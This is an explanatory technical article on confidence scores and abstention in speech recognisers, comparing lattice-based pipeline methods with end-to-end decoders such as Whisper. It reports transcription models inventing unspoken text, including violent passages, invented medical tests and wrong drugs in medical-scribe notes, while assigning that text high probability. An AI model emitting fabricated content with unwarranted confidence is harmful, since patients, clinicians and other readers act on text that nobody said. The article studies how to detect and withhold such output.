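# Calibrated Confidence and Abstention in End-to-End Speech Recognisers and Other Transcribing Models

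## What confidence scores are for and why end-to-end models lack them

All speech recognisers make mistakes when they turn recorded speech into text, and the people who rely on the text can rarely check all of it against the recording. Developers have therefore long attached confidence scores to the output. These are numbers, usually between 0 and 1, meant to indicate how likely a word, a segment or a whole utterance is to be right. The operator of a telephone booking line can use them to choose between acting on a request and asking the caller to repeat it. A transcription firm can send its editors only the doubtful passages. If a score is low enough, it may be better to output no text, which researchers call abstention.

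Many current recognisers are single neural networks that generate text directly from sound. They assign a probability to each piece of text they emit but do not normally produce a confidence score. The probability is easily mistaken for one because it also lies between 0 and 1 and often falls when the sound is poor.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of where this goes wrong, using Whisper, the recogniser OpenAI released in September 2022. In one recording, the speaker says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April 2023 Whisper transcribed this as "Take the bread and add butter", followed by "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." In May it produced the same first sentence, followed by an instruction to dip something in egg wash.

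### Two ways to build a recogniser

A pipeline recogniser consists of separately built models. An acoustic model scores how well each short slice of sound fits each speech sound. A pronunciation dictionary lists the speech sounds that make up each word, and a language model scores how probable a sequence of words is as language, whatever the recording contains. A search then looks for the word sequence with the highest value of

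P(audio | words) × P(words)

where the first factor comes from the acoustic model and the dictionary, and the second from the language model. For the bread sentence, the search carries "pick the bread" and "take the bread" forward side by side, each with its own running score, and drops a hypothesis only when it falls far behind the leader.

The search keeps the competing words and their scores, usually in a graph called a lattice, so software can compare the winning word with others that might have filled the same half second. The acoustic score is also separate from the language score, so a word that fits the sentence but not the sound shows up as a poor acoustic match. The search also has to account for the recording slice by slice, and each speech sound takes some minimum time, so a short pause has no room for nine extra words.

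An end-to-end generator replaces all of this with one network, which Koenecke and colleagues describe as the usual design among advanced systems. In Whisper, an encoder turns the audio into a series of numerical vectors, and a decoder produces text from them one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Each step depends on the audio and on the tokens the decoder has already emitted:

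P(text | audio) = P(token 1 | audio) × P(token 2 | audio, token 1) × P(token 3 | audio, tokens 1 and 2) × …

The decoder chooses one token at a time. It may keep a few alternative transcripts, but it doesn't build a broad record of competing words for each moment in the recording, and none of the probabilities it multiplies to score a transcript depends on the sound alone. The calculation also doesn't prevent the decoder from producing text after the speech has ended. To return an empty transcript, the decoder has to emit its end marker before any word.

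### What a token probability measures

At each step the network computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose that at the start of the bread recording only three tokens matter, with invented scores of 2.0 for "Take", 1.5 for "Pick" and 0 for "The". The exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1, which add up to 12.87, so "Take" gets a probability of 0.57, "Pick" 0.35 and "The" 0.08.

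Software usually reports the natural logarithm of the probability instead. For "Take" that is about −0.56, and a token with probability 1 has a log probability of 0. Logarithms turn the product above into a sum, and dividing that sum by the number of tokens gives an average that can be compared, to some extent, between short and long transcripts.

A transcription model can assign a low probability to an ordinary word. A user's post in *logprobs missing from Realtime Transcription API Responses*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces a response containing the Vietnamese sentence "Xin lỗi em không hiểu" (roughly, "Sorry, I don't understand"). The first token, "Xin", is an ordinary way to begin an apology, yet its log probability is −5.2024107, or about 0.55%. This value does not show whether the speaker said the word.

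High confidence in a word nobody said does more damage than low confidence in a near miss. Once the decoder has emitted "In a large mixing", the next word in almost any English text would be "bowl". If "bowl" scores 6, "bottle" 2 and "pot" 1, softmax assigns "bowl" a probability of 0.98, even though nobody in the recording said it. An operator who withheld every token below 0.7 would drop "Take", which is close to a word the speaker did say, and keep "bowl".

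This happens because the probability of the next token depends on both the audio and the earlier text, and either can raise it. Clear speech determines most tokens, but silence or noise gives no evidence for one word over another, so P(next token | audio, earlier tokens) reduces to P(next token | earlier tokens), which is an ordinary language model's prediction. It may be a good prediction of how such sentences continue, but it is unrelated to the recording. Each emitted token then becomes context for the next one, so an invented phrase raises the probability of its own continuation.

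OpenAI similarly hypothesises in the model card for *Whisper* that the output may include text nobody spoke because the model combines predicting the next word with transcribing the audio. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, states more flatly that the decoder's language prior takes over when the acoustic evidence is weak or absent. In Zolkepli's tests, Whisper large-v3 emitted words on 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone and on 97.0% of 600 clips of music. The correct transcript for such clips is empty, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out, so any text counts as invented. These figures fit the explanation, but they don't show what happens inside the network.

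### Misrecognition and fabrication

"Take" for "pick" is a misrecognition, meaning that the recogniser got a spoken word wrong. The mixing bowl is a fabrication, fluent text with no basis in the input. Many papers call this a hallucination. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (Frieske and Shi, 2024) defines it as output that is fluent and coherent but semantically unrelated to the source utterance. In one of the paper's examples, "millimeter" comes out as "miller made her", which is a misrecognition. In another, a sentence about a Captain Lake not looking like a London dandy comes out as a scene with somebody called Annabel, which is a hallucination.

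A reader can often correct a misrecognition because the wrong words sound somewhat like the right ones. Koenecke and colleagues give the example of "orchestra violence", which most people would realise should be about violins. Fabricated text has no such resemblance to the audio, so readers can't correct it this way. It also tends to be better English than the garbled text around it, which gives a proofreader less reason to check it.

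The boundary is not perfectly sharp. A decoder sometimes falls into a loop and repeats a phrase many times. Frieske and Shi class these loops separately, as oscillation, whereas Koenecke and colleagues count many of them as hallucinations, though not as harmful ones. Word error rate, the standard accuracy measure, can't distinguish these types of error because it counts wrong words whatever their cause.

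### How often it happens

Koenecke and colleagues made the count that later work cites most often, which describes Whisper as it was in 2023. They took 13,140 audio segments, averaging 10 seconds, from AphasiaBank, an archive of interviews with people who have aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) and a control group without it. They ran the segments through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023, then picked out those where the two transcripts differed by several tokens and ran longer than the human transcript, and checked these by hand.

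Invented text appeared in at least one of the two runs for 187 segments, or 1.4%. The share was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Those segments produced 312 fabricated transcripts, and the researchers judged 38% of them harmful because they depicted violence, made up names, relationships or illnesses, or imitated authority, as in "Thank you for watching!" In one case, the recogniser added a passage about killings to a speaker's description of a boy taking an umbrella. The true rate was probably higher, because the comparison would have missed any fabrication that was identical in both runs.

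Pauses seem to contribute to fabrication, which fits the idea that a language prior fills gaps in the sound. Non-vocal stretches made up 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia and 15% of the audio from the control group, and in a regression a larger non-vocal share was associated with a higher chance of fabrication. But the effect is small within each group. Among speakers with aphasia, segments with fabrications were 42.4% non-vocal and segments without were 40.6%, a difference too small to identify the bad transcripts on its own.

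By December 2023, after an update to Whisper, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced fabrications. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI produced none on the same segments, but the comparison somewhat favours them because the researchers had selected the segments for Whisper's failures. Much the same team ran a fairer test, reported in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026). In October 2023 they put longer AphasiaBank segments through six services and reviewed a subset of the transcripts by hand. They confirmed 56 fabrications from Whisper, a rate of at least 0.9%, and 53 of these were in transcripts of speakers with aphasia. They found none from the other five services. Modern speech recognisers therefore don't inevitably fabricate at Whisper's rate, at least on this kind of audio. Other models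 can still fabricate, since Frieske and Shi induced it in recognisers they trained themselves by mismatching some of the training transcripts and injecting noise into the audio.

The problem also affects medical scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note. Mei and colleagues cite press reporting that Nabla, a scribe built on Whisper, had transcribed more than 7 million visits. The best documented recent case is in the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), which reports that the province's purchasing agency gave every bidding scribe vendor the same two simulated consultations and asked medical professionals to evaluate the resulting notes. Nine of the 20 approved vendors had systems that fabricated content. Some notes referred the patient for therapy or ordered blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and some recorded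 "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. The accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of the total score, with no minimum mark.

Two recordings can show how many products can fabricate, but not how often they do it per visit. A scribe summarises as well as transcribes, and the invented blood tests may have come from the summarising step. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, objected that the errors arose in testing and not during appointments. That is true of these recordings, but the vendors passed the test and doctors could then buy their systems. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) more fairly cautions that the findings cover tools available up to the summer of 2025 and that the products change quickly.

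### Calibration and discrimination

Commercial services return numbers with their transcripts, but the numbers mean different things. OpenAI offers token log probabilities on request, for some models, "to understand the model's confidence in the transcription". AssemblyAI's *How are word/transcript level confidence scores calculated?* explains that the company uses the models' word probabilities directly as confidence scores and averages them for the transcript. Deepgram's *Understanding Word Confidence Scores* describes its score as an estimate of the probability that the word is correct. This is the right quantity to estimate, but the description alone isn't evidence that the estimates are accurate.

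A sample response in Google Cloud's *Specify word-level accuracy confidence levels* gives "Brooklyn" and "Bridge" the same confidence, 0.98762906, which is strange if these are separate estimates. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3 Transcription* lists word-level confidence as unsupported for Chirp 3, the company's latest generative recogniser, and states that the value the service returns "isn't truly a confidence score".

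A useful confidence score needs to be both calibrated and discriminating. Calibration means that scores match observed accuracy, so 80% of the words scored 0.8 are right. Discrimination means that wrong or invented words score lower than correct ones. A score can have either property without the other. If a recogniser gets 95% of its words right and scores every word 0.95, its scores are perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish correct words from wrong ones. If scores have both properties, halving them all preserves the ranking but makes the numbers badly misleading.

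Suppose that in the bread transcript the model gives "bread", which the speaker said, a probability of 0.90, and "bowl", which the model invented, a probability of 0.98. Rescaling can lower both numbers, but if it preserves their order, no threshold will remove "bowl" and keep "bread". Calibration therefore cannot fix a failure to discriminate between correct and invented words. Rescaling token probabilities may work quite well for misheard words, but it is not enough when the errors are fabrications.

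Confidence scores also do not transfer between providers or types of audio. Soniox's vendor guide, *Confidence scores in speech recognition*, advises customers to choose a threshold by testing on their own audio and warns that a 0.9 from one provider is not comparable to a 0.9 from another.

### From a score to a decision

Withholding output can mean rejecting the whole utterance or abstaining on single words. Rejecting the bread utterance removes the mixing bowl, but it also discards "the bread" and "butter", which were right. That matters little on a live telephone line, where the caller can repeat the utterance, but the speaker in an archived interview can't. Abstaining on words would give something like "[?] the bread and [?] butter". *RAS* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues for such gaps because discarding a full sentence loses valuable partial information. A gap is still not quite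 right for a fabrication, because it suggests that somebody spoke and the recogniser could not make out the words, whereas the correct output after "butter" is nothing.

An operator who wants an end-to-end generator to withhold doubtful text therefore has to add a confidence score, calibrate it, set a threshold and decide what happens to rejected output. The score must respond to the audio and not only to the fluency of the text. It should be calibrated on transcribed recordings from the actual setting, including some with long pauses and some with no speech, because clean speech does not include the cases that produce fabrications. The threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. A hospital may accept many needless queries to avoid one invented prescription, while a company captioning videos probably would not. For rejected output, the system might leave a marked gap, ask the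 speaker to repeat, or send the passage to a person with the audio attached. Guidelines for Ontario's scribe programme told doctors to review the notes, but the Auditor General of Ontario found that the programme did not require them to confirm that they had done so.

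## How pipeline recognisers scored words and rejected utterances

A pipeline recogniser scores every transcript it considers, but that score is not the probability that the transcript is right. Williams and Renals (1997), in *Confidence Measures for Hybrid HMM/ANN Speech Recognition*, trace the problem to a term that the search leaves out. By Bayes' theorem,

P(words | audio) = P(audio | words) × P(words) / P(audio)

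P(audio) is the same for every candidate transcript of one recording, so the search can ignore it and still find the best candidate. But without it, scores from different recordings are not comparable. A long recording usually gets a lower score than a short one, even if every word of its transcript is right.

Developers had two main ways to restore the missing term. They could add up the scores of all the competing transcripts in the lattice, or train an extra acoustic model to represent sound in general.

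### Word posteriors from a lattice

A word's posterior probability is its probability given the audio. In a lattice, it is a share of the total score:

P(word | audio) = summed scores of the paths containing the word / summed scores of all paths

A small example lattice for "pick the bread", with invented scores, has two copies of "pick". One ends at 0.30 seconds and the other at 0.34, because the boundary between two spoken words is rarely exact.

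| Path | Link scores | Path score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick (to 0.30 s), the, bread | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| pick (to 0.34 s), the, bread | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| take (to 0.34 s), the, bread | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| pick (to 0.30 s), bread | 0.4 × 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The path scores add up to 0.50. The highest-scoring path is "take the bread", so an ordinary search would output "take". But the other three paths contain "pick", and together they make up 60% of the total score, against 40% for "take".

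Real lattices have far too many paths to list. Mangu, Brill and Stolcke (2000), in *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, counted about 10^81 in the lattices for 2,427 telephone utterances. The forward-backward algorithm gets the same sums without listing anything. A forward pass works from left to right and stores, at each junction, the total score of all the ways to reach it. A backward pass works from the end and stores the total score of all the ways to finish. The posterior of a link is then

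forward total at its start × its own score × backward total at its end / total for the whole lattice

Two links reach the junction at 0.34 seconds, "pick" with a score of 0.3 and "take" with 0.5, so the junction's forward total is 0.8. The copy of "the" that begins there scores 0.5, and "bread" completes the path with 0.8. The posterior for this copy of "the" is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.50 = 0.64, which covers two of the paths in the table.

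The algorithm gives each link its own posterior, so the two copies of "pick" get 0.36 and 0.24, both below the 0.40 for "take". Software therefore has to merge overlapping copies of the same word. Mangu and colleagues say that Wessel, Macherey and Ney did this by adding up the posteriors of a word's links that share a common moment in the recording.

This works only if the developer first scales down the acoustic scores. The acoustic model treats each slice of sound as independent of its neighbours, but successive slices of one vowel are nearly identical, so the model counts much the same evidence many times. Suppose two hypotheses have equal language scores and their acoustic log scores differ by 12. Without scaling, the better one is e^12, or about 163,000, times as probable, and its posterior is 0.99999. If the developer divides the acoustic log scores by 12, the ratio falls to 2.7 and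 the posterior to 0.73.

Mangu and colleagues used this formula:

log P(words | audio) = log P(words) + log P(pronunciation | words) + (1/λ) × log P(audio | words, pronunciation) − C

C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and λ is the language model weight already used in the recogniser's search. λ was 12 for telephone conversations and 13 for broadcast news. Scaling all the log scores down by the same factor doesn't change the order of the hypotheses, which is all the search uses, but it strongly affects the posteriors. Even the classic lattice posterior therefore contains a constant that was tuned by experiment on separate recordings.

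### Confusion networks

Words in a large lattice overlap irregularly, and it is often unclear which ones compete with each other. Mangu and colleagues simplified the lattice into a row of slots, each holding a few candidate words with their posteriors, and called the result a confusion network.

Their algorithm first drops links with a posterior below 0.001, because a single improbable path with "be" before "me" would otherwise stop it from treating the two words as alternatives. It then merges copies of the same word that overlap in time. Finally, it groups different words that compete for the same position, starting with those that are probable and sound alike, until the slots form a single sequence.

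Some paths may have no word at a given slot. The posteriors in that slot then add up to less than 1, and the algorithm assigns the remainder to an empty word. The bread lattice gives

- pick 0.60, take 0.40
- the 0.96, no word 0.04
- bread 1.00

Choosing the best candidate in each slot gives "pick the bread", which is what the speaker said. The empty candidate helps prevent insertions because its posterior estimates the probability that there was no word at that point. When that posterior is the highest in a slot, the recogniser outputs nothing there.

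One of the paper's examples shows that the most probable sentence may not contain the most probable words. The speaker said "I'm doing fine". The recogniser's most probable sentence was "I do inside", with a posterior of 0.16, but its three words had posteriors of only 0.34, 0.29 and 0.16. Choosing the most probable word in each slot gave "by doing fine", which has one error instead of three. Over the 2,427 utterances from the Switchboard collection of telephone conversations, choosing words this way cut the word error rate from 38.5% to 37.3%.

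That is a modest gain, but the slots also showed which words to trust. A quarter of the slots had only one candidate, which was right 97% of the time. Another quarter had two, and the higher-scoring one was right 90% of the time. When the top two scores were close, choosing the higher was hardly better than picking at random.

### Why lattice posteriors were too high

In the bread lattice, "bread" has a posterior of 1.00 only because the search kept no alternative to it. If the search had discarded "pick the red", with a path score of 0.05, restoring that path would raise the total to 0.55 and lower the posterior of "bread" to 0.50 / 0.55, or 0.91. Mangu and colleagues acknowledge that lattice posteriors tend to be too high because the lattice holds only a subset of the possible word sequences. Even choosing the most accurate path through each of their Switchboard lattices would have left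 a word error rate of 9.5%, so the correct word was often missing from the lattice.

Developers corrected the scores with a second model, such as logistic regression or a decision tree, fitted to words labelled right or wrong. Hillard and Ostendorf (2006), in *Compensating for Word Posterior Estimation Bias in Confusion Networks*, addressed the cause more directly. They trained a classifier to estimate the probability that the correct word was missing from a slot, then adjusted the other posteriors so that the total remained one. If that probability were 0.10 in the first bread slot, "pick" would fall from 0.60 to 0.54 and "take" from 0.40 to 0.36. The method reduced the overall bias and improved the confidence estimates.

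The correction is useful because an operator can weigh an accurate probability directly against the harm of an error, as in Chow's reject rule. But pipeline recognisers, like end-to-end generators, did not produce calibrated confidence without correction.

### Rejection as a hypothesis test

A lattice compares words only with other words, so if a caller coughs, the candidates' posteriors still add up to 1 even though every candidate is wrong. To reject the cough, the recogniser needs a model of what else the sound might be. Developers called this a filler, garbage or background model, and often trained it on speech of all kinds.

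The recogniser then tests the hypothesis that the recognised words produced the audio against the alternative that something else did. It accepts the words if

P(audio | recognised words) / P(audio | filler model) > threshold

Suppose the model for "bread" gives a stretch of sound an average log score of −6.0 per slice and the filler model gives it −6.8. The log ratio is 0.8, which favours the word. On a noisier line both scores might fall by 3, to −9.0 and −9.8, but the log ratio would still be 0.8. For a cough, the filler might score −8.0 and "bread" −9.5, a log ratio of −1.5, and the recogniser would reject the word. A threshold on the raw score for "bread" would treat the noisy word (−9.0) and the cough (−9.5) much alike.

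*Likelihood Ratio Decoding and Confidence Measures for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Lleida and Rose, 1996) combined two models in the denominator of the likelihood ratio. A background model, trained on all the utterances, cancels out variation that affects any speech on that line. An "imposter" model for each speech sound, trained on cases where the recogniser had wrongly reported that sound, represents the sounds often mistaken for it. The test can reject a correct word (a type I error) or accept a wrong one (a type II error).

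#### Scoring by speech sound

A system with thousands of words can't easily have a separate threshold for each. It can instead score phones, the few dozen speech sounds that make up all its words. Rivlin, Cohen and colleagues (1996), in *A Phone-Dependent Confidence Measure for Utterance Rejection*, calculated the posterior probability of the recognised phone in each slice of sound and averaged these probabilities over the utterance. They could then apply one global threshold to any sequence of words.

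With scores averaged in a way that adjusted for the duration of each phone, the method rejected spoken company names about as well as a filler model did, in some cases with less computation. It did substantially worse when every slice counted equally. A likely reason is that a long, clear vowel then outweighs several short consonants, which may be the only sounds that distinguish one name from another.

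Lleida and Rose compared two ways of combining phone scores into a word score, the ordinary average and the geometric mean. Suppose the three phones of "pick" score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Their ordinary average is 0.63, which passes a threshold of 0.5, but their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.43, which fails. The geometric mean gives more weight to the worst phone, and it separated right words from wrong ones better. Once they had mapped the phone scores to a range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function, the two averages performed about equally, but the geometric mean was less sensitive to the exact threshold.

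#### Verifying after the search or during it

The simplest arrangement has two passes. The recogniser first produces words with their start and end times, and a verifier then applies the likelihood ratio to each stretch of sound. A developer can add this to an existing recogniser, but the verifier has to use the recogniser's word boundaries even when they are wrong. Lleida and Rose also built a one-pass version that searches for the word sequence with the highest likelihood ratio, so it tests many candidates instead of only the top one.

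They compared the two on calls to an automated service that answered questions about films showing nearby. The system had a vocabulary of 570 words, and 275 of the 752 test utterances did not fit its grammar. The one-pass version did better at every threshold. Training the models specifically to separate right words from wrong ones improved the results by more than 40% at the best threshold for sentences that fitted the grammar, but by only a little over 15% for those that did not, which are the ones callers most need the system to reject.

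### Recordings with no speech in them

A pipeline recogniser's search has to account for every slice of sound, but it could still output words for noise. Yao (1998), in *Utterance Verification in Large Vocabulary Spoken Language Understanding System*, tested a recogniser from AT&T's "How May I Help You?" telephone service on 784 recordings that contained only silence, background noise or other non-speech sound. The recogniser returned nothing for about 30% of them and output words for the other 543.

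That is 69%, between Whisper's rates on room tone and on music in Zolkepli's tests. The recordings differ too much to rank the systems, but the older design also produced text for audio without speech.

Yao, however, had a separate acoustic test to apply afterwards. Yao averaged the likelihood-ratio scores of the words in each transcript and tried to use the result to separate the 543 false transcripts from 1,000 ordinary test utterances. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the test accepted 9.7% of the false transcripts and rejected 9.7% of the ordinary utterances. A service using this threshold would remove about 490 of the 543 false transcripts and ask roughly 97 of 1,000 callers to repeat themselves. That is a lot of repeats for some services, though a different threshold would reduce them and let more noise through.

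Finding single wrong words within real speech was harder, with an equal error rate of 21.7%. Yao then converted the scores into probabilities by counting how often each word had been right at each score level. For example, "my" had scored between 0.4 and 0.5 on 220 occasions and been right on 97, so a new "my" in that range got a probability of 0.44. This lowered the equal error rate only slightly, to 21.1%, as expected from a method that mostly rescales the scores. The small improvement came from using a different mapping for each word.

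### Combining several kinds of evidence

In *Neural-Network Based Measures of Confidence for Word Recognition*, Weintraub, Beaufays and colleagues (1997) trained a small neural network with 13 inputs to predict whether each recognised word was correct. Five inputs compared the word's acoustic score with a more general model's score, four came from the language model, and three were posteriors calculated from a list of the best transcripts. The last was the number of phones in the word, since recognisers tend to get short words wrong more often.

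The researchers trained the network on about 20,500 words from Switchboard and tested it on 2,400. The recogniser had recognised 51.11% of the test words correctly, so accepting every word would have given an error rate of 48.89%.

| Evidence for accepting or rejecting a word | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| None (accept every word) | 48.89% |
| Language-model probability given the two preceding words | 46.16% |
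| Best acoustic score | 34.73% |
| Posterior from the list of best transcripts | 31.38% |
| All 13 inputs | 27.70% |

The language-model figure is the most relevant to end-to-end generators. How well a word followed from the preceding text gave hardly any evidence that the speaker had said it. Comparing the sound with a general model gave much more evidence, and comparing the word with its rivals gave more still. Removing the posterior from the inputs raised the error to 29.55%, more than removing any other input did.

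The network's scores were also well calibrated. They stayed close to the diagonal when plotted against observed accuracy. Their normalised cross entropy, which measures the gain over giving every word the same average score, works out at about 0.20. The best combination still made the wrong decision on more than a quarter of the words. Conversational telephone speech was very hard for recognisers of the 1990s, so these figures are a poor guide to later pipeline systems.

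Williams and Renals (1997) found a similar advantage for measures based on competing words on clearer speech from a collection of business-news recordings. Their test set had 1,122 correct words and 1,122 wrong ones, so guessing would give an error of 0.5. The best word-level measure, a count of the competing words at each moment, reduced the error to 0.27. Williams and Renals (1998) report in *Confidence Measures Derived from an Acceptor HMM* that the same count did badly on broadcast news, where the language model fitted the speech less well.

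### Unknown words and odd pronunciations

A pipeline recogniser can output only the words in its dictionary. When a speaker uses a name that is missing from it, the recogniser substitutes whatever fits best, and with a large dictionary the substitute may differ from the real word by a single phone. Williams and Renals (1998) argue that such substitutions lower confidence only slightly, whereas non-speech sounds match every word model badly and are much easier to reject. They tested this by cutting the dictionary from 60,000 words to 5,000, which raised the share of spoken words not in the dictionary from 0.58% to 8.56%. Rejection became much more useful, as would be expected if the substitutes fitted less well.

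Confidence can also drop slightly when the recogniser is right. The dictionary in their earlier experiments listed "usual" with five phones, including a second "oo" sound before the final "l". In one recording, the acoustic model detected almost no trace of that sound. The recogniser still chose the right word, but the word's score fell because the speaker's pronunciation didn't match the dictionary entry. A threshold strict enough to catch unknown names would reject many words like this one.

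A single rejection threshold did not suit every recording. In the 1998 tests on broadcast news, the threshold that worked best overall rejected too much clean studio speech and too little of the noisiest material.

End-to-end generators avoid part of this problem because they build words from smaller tokens. This lets them spell names that appear in no dictionary, but it also lets them produce names that nobody said.

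### What an end-to-end generator lacks

In theory, an end-to-end generator has an advantage because the product of its token probabilities already estimates P(text | audio). A pipeline recogniser has to reconstruct this quantity from its lattice to account for the missing P(audio). But the product is the probability of one exact transcript, and a confidence score for "bread" requires the sum of the probabilities of all transcripts that have "bread" at that point.

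That sum takes little computation in a lattice because paths rejoin. A pipeline's language model typically conditions on only the previous word or two, so paths through "pick" and "take" can soon merge and share everything that follows. A decoder like Whisper's conditions each token on all the text so far, so "pick the" and "take the" remain separate histories. Their continuations can differ at every later step, so the forward-backward shortcut can't be used.

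Some end-to-end designs stay closer to the older pipeline recognisers. In connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the network gives each slice of sound a probability for every token and for a blank, which means "no new token here". The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to spread its tokens and blanks along the recording. A transducer works similarly but adds a network that processes the tokens emitted so far, so its probabilities depend on the earlier text as well as the sound.

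| Ingredient | Pipeline recogniser | Decoder like Whisper's | CTC | Transducer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals at each moment | Lattice of words | A few whole transcripts at most | Token probabilities for each slice | Token probabilities for each slice, given one text history |
| Score that ignores earlier output | Acoustic model | None | Largely kept | Mixed with text history |
| Model of other sounds | Filler or background model | None | None | None |
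| Time alignment | Part of the search | Estimated afterwards, if at all | Part of the calculation | Part of the calculation |
| Route to empty output | Silence, or an empty slot | End marker before any word | Blanks throughout | Blanks throughout |

The alignment in CTC limits runaway text. A CTC model can emit at most one token per slice of audio, and it doesn't use its own output as context, so "in a large mixing" would not raise the probability of "bowl" the way it does in Whisper. The protection is incomplete because the network processes a wide stretch of audio at once and can learn some patterns of the language from its training transcripts. A transducer does use its earlier output as context, which brings back some of the risk.

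CTC also resembles the recogniser in Williams and Renals (1997), whose acoustic model was a neural network that gave phone probabilities for each slice of audio. Williams and Renals saw it as an advantage that these scores could be compared between recordings without a filler model. A filler model can still help, because a CTC network divides its probability between tokens and a blank, with no separate category for a cough. It will handle a cough well only if it was trained to output blanks for such sounds.

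For ordinary recognition errors, the loss of the lattice may not matter much. Caranica, Oneaţă and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Estimation for Lattice-Based and Lattice-Free Automatic Speech Recognition*, compared lattice-based and end-to-end confidence scores on Romanian speech. A lattice-based recogniser wrote the transcripts, and an end-to-end model trained partly with CTC then gave each token a probability. A word's end-to-end score was the lowest probability among its tokens. A correct word outscored a wrong one 84% of the time on the easier of two test sets and 87% on the harder. The researchers judged the end-to-end scores comparable to or better than the lattice scores.

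Part of that success came from having two recognisers. When the researchers used the probability of the end-to-end model's own most probable token, regardless of what the lattice recogniser had written, the figures fell to 72% and 79%. The higher figures therefore reflect agreement between two separately built systems, which an operator with a single generator does not have. The test also provides little evidence about fabrication, because the errors came from a lattice-based recogniser and were probably mostly misheard words.

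## Labelling fabricated output and measuring a detector

To test whether a confidence score detects fabrication, researchers need to know which transcripts contain it. Counting wrong words was enough for most tests of pipeline recognisers, but it doesn't separate misheard words from invented ones. Researchers have tried having people listen to the audio, calculating scores from the reference transcript and the recogniser's output, and asking a language model to compare the two texts.

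### Labels from people who listened

In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven recognisers on each of 57,390 segments from English earnings calls and picked the segments on which the transcripts differed most, since disagreement suggests difficult audio. Ten paid annotators then compared the transcripts with the recordings and marked any words that had "no phonetic correspondence with the content of the audio signal". Two annotators handled each file and a third settled their disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and reaches 1 when two people always agree, was 0.87.

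The annotators worked from the audio rather than the reference, the human transcript supplied with each recording. This was sensible because they often found the reference to be wrong.

HALAS covers 3,611 recordings. The annotators marked 858 of Whisper large-v3's transcripts (23.8%) as wholly or partly fabricated. Across the seven recognisers, the share ranged from 21.4% to 43.8%. These figures don't measure how often recognisers fabricate in ordinary use, because the selection favoured segments likely to cause trouble. Many of the fabrications are very short. Ten phrases account for 59% of those from Whisper large-v3, and the most common fabrications across the recognisers include "you", "thank you" and "okay".

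The annotators excluded recordings without speech, so HALAS contains no recordings of only silence or music, where Whisper invents text most readily. It covers one language and one kind of event. The phonetic criterion may also miss a few cases, since an invented word that happens to sound like a spoken one would be labelled a misrecognition.

### Labels from comparing two texts

Listening is slow, so Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models*, used formulas instead. Their benchmark, SHALLOW, compares each transcript with the reference and gives it four scores:

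- lexical fabrication, for inserted, substituted and deleted words
- phonetic fabrication, for how different the two texts would sound
- morphological error, for changes in grammar and sentence structure
- semantic error, for changes in meaning, which language models estimate

The lexical score is

0.5 × share of words inserted + 0.3 × share substituted + 0.2 × share deleted

Insertions have the highest weight because they are the most likely to have no basis in the audio. In one of the paper's test sentences, the reference is "They are playing chess outside" and the output adds "with magical stones". Three of the eight output words are insertions, so the score is 0.5 × 3/8, or 0.19. In another, "They joined us for dinner" becomes "They came over to eat with us", which keeps the meaning but scores twice as high, at 0.38, because it changes more words.

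The semantic score ranks those two correctly, at 0.29 for the stones and 0.17 for the dinner. It does worse with misheard words. When a recogniser turned "is my cut infected" into "is my cat infected", the semantic score was 0.56, although "cat" is plainly a mishearing. The score works better as a measure of harm. It reached 0.61 when a recogniser dropped "not" from "i can not rotate my neck", which is an error of one word in six by word error rate.

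SHALLOW is therefore useful for comparing how models fail, but none of its four scores uses the audio, so they can't show whether the speaker said a particular word. Koudounas and colleagues used 1,050 sentence pairs they had generated with GPT-4o, a language model, to check that the scores separate different types of error. The scores may not separate real fabrications as clearly.

Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, needed a yes-or-no label for tens of thousands of transcripts. They adapted SHALLOW's semantic score to several languages and labelled an output as fabricated if

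word error rate + semantic score > 0.7

They chose the threshold using 1,950 transcripts of European Parliament speeches that they had labelled by hand, of which 142 were fabricated. The rule's precision, the share of its positive labels that were right, was 0.979. Its recall, the share of fabrications it found, was 0.443, so it found about 63 of the 142 and wrongly labelled one or two other transcripts as fabricated.

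Waldendorf and colleagues accepted the low recall to keep the fabricated examples clean for training. But the rule then counts the fabrications it misses, about 79 in every 100, as good output, and a detector that catches one is marked as raising a false alarm. The rule also undercounts fabrications overall. If its precision and recall were the same on new recordings, it would label about 45 outputs as fabricated for every 100 real fabrications, so the 1.1% it found in English speeches would correspond to a true rate of roughly 2.4%.

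The rule most easily misses short inventions in long sentences. HALAS includes fabrications in transcripts with a word error rate of only 6.25%, or one wrong word in 16. The rule would catch such a transcript only if its semantic score exceeded 0.64. SHALLOW gives a score of 0.66 when "He destroyed the fence" replaces "He painted the fence", but an extra "okay" would score far lower.

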